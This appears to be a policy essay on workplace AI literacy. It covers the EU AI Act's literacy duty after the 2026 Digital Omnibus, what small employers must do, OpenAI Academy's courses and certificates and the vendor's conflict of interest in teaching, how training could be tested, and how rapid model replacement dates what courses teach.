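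The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says that a strict AI literacy duty did not suit every kind of organisation and added to the burden on smaller firms. It also calls AI literacy a "strategic priority", regardless of what the law requires. But the duty matters most for firms that don't already treat literacy as a priority, and the amendment requires less of them.

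In practice, the change is smaller than the new wording suggests. The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, guidance from before the amendment, did not require employers to test their staff, obtain certificates or run a particular course. It did expect them to

- give staff a general understanding of AI and of the systems the organisation uses;
- work out whether the organisation develops AI or only uses it;
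- consider what could go wrong with each system;
- choose training that fits those risks and what staff already know.

The Commission warned that telling people to read a system's instructions might not be enough, but it never defined "sufficient" in a way a regulator could measure. The amendment mainly gives employers a better defence. If an employee still doesn't know that chatbots invent facts, the employer can now say that it offered reasonable training and did not have to guarantee the result.

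National market surveillance authorities enforce the duty and can impose penalties under national law. They could begin enforcing it on 2 August 2026, six days after the new wording took effect. The Commission expected penalties to be more likely when poor training had led to an incident. A company blog, 9am.works (2026), quotes a July update of the guidance that keeps the date and the possibility of penalties.

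The range of systems the duty covers is less clear. Cabral (2025) pointed out that the definition of literacy refers to people's rights and obligations under the act. Many simple AI systems create no such rights or obligations, so he concluded that Article 4 could not apply to them. The Commission reads the duty broadly and includes firms whose staff use ChatGPT to write advertisements or translate text. The Omnibus did not change the definition, so a court may eventually have to decide.

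### What a small employer has to do

For example, an estate agency in Cologne might have six employees who use ChatGPT to write advertisements for flats and translate emails from foreign tenants, and a freelance photographer who uses it to write captions. The agency would be a deployer, and its duty would cover all seven people.

In *AI literacy*, Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says employers should find out who uses which AI systems and what the risks are, design suitable measures, and then record and review them. The owner of an estate agency could do this in an afternoon. She might show everyone an advertisement in which ChatGPT has added a balcony to a flat that has none, ask them to check each draft against the floor plan, and tell them not to paste in tenants' bank details. She would then note the date, the topics and who attended. She does not need an outside certificate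 or an AI officer. She could get help from a German network of about 100 AI instructors that supports small firms.

The notes matter because the Bundesnetzagentur warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if someone suffers harm. If a tenant signed a lease because of the imaginary balcony, the owner could use her notes to prove that she had trained her staff, but not that anyone checks the floor plans. She would learn more about whether they do by comparing ten published advertisements with the flats.

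The agency would have to do more if it bought software to screen job applicants, which the act treats as high-risk. Employers must ensure that people who operate such systems have enough training to oversee them, though the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 at the earliest. Interface proposes three levels of training that reflect this difference:

1. Everyone learns what AI is, which systems the organisation uses, what can go wrong and whom to tell.
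2. People who need a particular system for their job also learn its limits and how to check its output.
3. People who oversee high-risk systems also learn to recognise malfunctions and overrule the system. The employer assesses their competence at least once a year, and whenever the system changes.

An employee who writes advertisements with ChatGPT every day would belong at the second level, where Interface suggests that employers keep training records and a written explanation of why the training fits the job. Only the third level requires an assessment of what people can do, so even under this stricter scheme nobody would have to check whether such an employee had learned anything.

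### OpenAI's courses and certificates

In *Expanding economic opportunity with AI*, OpenAI committed to certifying 10 million Americans by 2030, or about two million a year for five years. According to Interface, the British government is working with Google, Microsoft and IBM to train 10 million workers by the same year.

OpenAI launched OpenAI Academy in September 2024, and it now has 14 free online courses. The three basic ones take about four hours in total. They teach people to write clearer requests and check the answers, turn a successful use into a repeatable procedure, and give work to agents with points at which a person reviews it. Each course ends with an optional test of 10 to 20 questions drawn from a bank of 50. Learners who score at least 80% get a badge, and those who fail can try again with a new selection of questions.

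OpenAI says in its course guide that these Academy badges "are not certifications". It runs a separate certification programme inside ChatGPT, whose first course was also called AI Foundations. OpenAI said that completing that course would verify "job-ready AI skills", and tested it with employers including Walmart and John Deere. An employer who sees "AI Foundations" on a CV could therefore easily mistake an Academy badge for the certification.

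Full certification requires more courses and a practical project. In written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, OpenAI's Chaya Nayak argued that certification would show employers that a person can use AI effectively and responsibly at work. A project is better evidence of this than a short quiz, but people may be more careful when someone is assessing them than during a busy workday.

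OpenAI's public figures provide little evidence about any of these results. *OpenAI Academy Marks Two Years, Launches Community Trainer Program* (2026) reports more than 250 events and more than 4 million people engaging with the Academy's content, which could include people who watched only half a video. The earlier figures were also imprecise. In 2025, OpenAI first wrote that the Academy had helped more than 2 million people find training and support, then gave the figure as more than 2 million Americans in a workforce plan (OpenAI, 2025).

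Outsiders would need at least three numbers to judge the programme: how many people finished a course, how many earned a certification, and how many now do better work than similar colleagues who did neither. Only the last measures readiness, and it is the hardest to obtain because people who volunteer for a course are probably already keener on AI.

Some of the Academy's newer work may be more useful than its online courses. At one event, more than 1,600 teachers, administrators and school district leaders in eight cities practised with AI. In September OpenAI began training staff from schools, small-business networks and community groups to run their own workshops. They must pass a teaching assessment before they lead a session. Unlike a multiple-choice test, a local trainer can watch people use AI on their own work and correct bad habits.

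### Who should teach people to use AI?

OpenAI is open about the commercial purpose of its courses. When it announced the three basic ones in June, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it views learning "as part of deployment" and that training would "shorten the distance between deployment and value". At the end of the announcement, it invites organisations to contact its sales team. Of the Academy's 14 courses, 13 focus on an OpenAI product.

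The Korea Times' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) quotes OpenAI on its customers: "As people gain confidence in the technology, they use it more deeply." OpenAI earns more from each business user than from other users, so it benefits when a course makes its business customers' staff more confident, whether or not the course improves their judgement. Confidence can conflict with good judgement, for example if an accountant uses ChatGPT for more of a client's tax return and checks less of it.

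The conflict of interest probably affects what the courses leave out more than what they teach. OpenAI's courses cover checking results and deciding where a person must stay in charge. The Korea Times reports that many businesses are switching to less advanced models to save money, but OpenAI has little reason to teach customers when a competitor's cheaper model would be good enough, and even less reason to teach them when they would be better off without AI.

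Anthropic, which offers courses in AI fluency, has the same conflict of interest. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI also fund an academy for American teachers. Three competitors are less likely than one to let a course promote a single product, but all three gain if schools use more AI. A teachers' course from an independent body might spend more time on homework that pupils should do without AI.

Companies have advantages as teachers. They know their products' weaknesses better than anyone, they can pay for free courses, and they lose customers if badly trained staff make expensive mistakes. Britain's arrangement keeps some of these advantages while giving companies less control. Companies develop the short courses, but a public body, Skills England, publishes the benchmark for assessing them, so a company can't decide alone what counts as knowing enough.

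### The "capability overhang"

OpenAI's broader argument for its courses is that people use far less of its systems than they could, a gap it calls a "capability overhang". If that is right, training could bring large benefits even if AI stopped improving. In its 2025 workforce plan, OpenAI goes further and argues that access to AI should be a right, with training and a jobs platform to help people benefit from it. It discussed workers' transitions again in an April 2026 paper on industrial policy.

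There is good evidence that people often fail to benefit from a model's abilities. In the experiment with difficult medical cases, GPT-4 alone did much better than doctors who could consult it. But the size of the overhang depends on how much of the unused capability people need. A plumber who asks ChatGPT to draft an invoice once a week may already be using it as much as he should. Some people also hold back for good reasons, as when a lawyer won't give a model her clients' secrets.

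More use does not automatically bring better results for firms either. In August 2026 the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were extending AI agents beyond trials. Yet the share of respondents reporting any effect of AI on operating profit had stayed at 37%. The two figures describe different groups, and new agents may take a year or more to pay for themselves. Still, if staff's lack of skill were the main obstacle to large profits, the spread of training and use should by now have raised the share reporting an effect at least a little.

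Firms may instead lack the time to check AI output, or may not have reorganised their work. At the software company whose developers doubled their output, people already knew how to use AI, and careful review became the bottleneck, so another course on writing prompts would have made the problem worse. Training also does less for workers whose jobs disappear than for those whose jobs change. OpenAI hopes that its jobs platform will match certified workers with employers, but this depends on employers having jobs to fill.

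### Does training improve judgement?

Researchers are not yet good at measuring AI literacy. A 2024 review cited by Interface found that existing tests were designed for students or the general public, not for people at work. Researchers had checked few beyond basic validity, and none across cultures. Interface therefore advises the EU not to introduce a certificate until it has a reliable test, because employers might otherwise buy untested courses as a formality. OpenAI has instead started by setting a target for certificates.

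A good trial of this training would not be very difficult to run. An insurer could randomly choose half of its claims staff to take a course. A month later, it could give all the staff the same AI-written summaries of claims, some with planted errors, and count how many errors each group caught. It should also count how often people rejected correct summaries, because otherwise a course that only made them suspicious of everything would look like a success. Asking people how confident they feel would be cheaper, but their confidence can rise either because they have become better at checking or because they have stopped checking.

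Penda's experience in Kenya comes closest to this. Its clinical officers left fewer red alerts unresolved after coaching, though better software may have helped. But we can infer little about a one-hour online course from weeks of coaching on real cases.

In Anthropic's test with planted commands, even professional testers missed most of the dangerous ones. They presumably knew that AI makes mistakes, so teaching people this is unlikely to be enough. Interface notes that company training often focuses on productivity and tools at the expense of limitations and possible harms. Besides training people, employers may need to give them fewer things to approve and more time for each.

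### When the model changes after five weeks

What a course teaches about a particular model can quickly become outdated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which went to cyber defenders first, reached paying subscribers of the Gemini app in mid-October 2026. About five weeks later, on 18 November, Google removed it from the app's menu without formally explaining why, according to Jagran Josh's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon to Replace Argon* (2026). Mint's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon with Carbon-level performance at 3x speed* confirms that a new model, Neon, replaced it.

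An online course takes an hour or two, but training a whole workforce takes much longer. If a firm with 1,000 employees had started training 50 a week on the day Argon arrived, it would have trained 250 by the time Argon disappeared. The other 750 would have needed a different course, and the first 250 would have needed an update.

The update matters because models differ in how much checking they need. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 15% for Argon and 54% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Someone who learned how often to check answers by using Argon could trust Astra far too much. A firm that followed OpenAI's advice and built a repeatable procedure around one model would also have to retest that procedure with the next model.

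The app around the model changes too. InfoCom's Greek report *Το Gemini 4 Argon έρχεται στην εφαρμογή Gemini* (2026) describes a new setting, introduced at the same time as Argon, that lets Gemini work on tasks while the user is away. By then, Gemini could connect to more than 40 services, including grocery ordering and restaurant booking. Users who had learned to check Gemini's answers now also had to decide what to let it do without them.

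Companies will probably have to teach the details of each new model, because they can update lessons about their own products faster than a school or a regulator can. A public body could concentrate on habits that remain useful when the models change. For example, an employee who switches from the Argon model to Neon can keep comparing every figure with the original invoice, but has to relearn which figures the model tends to get wrong.
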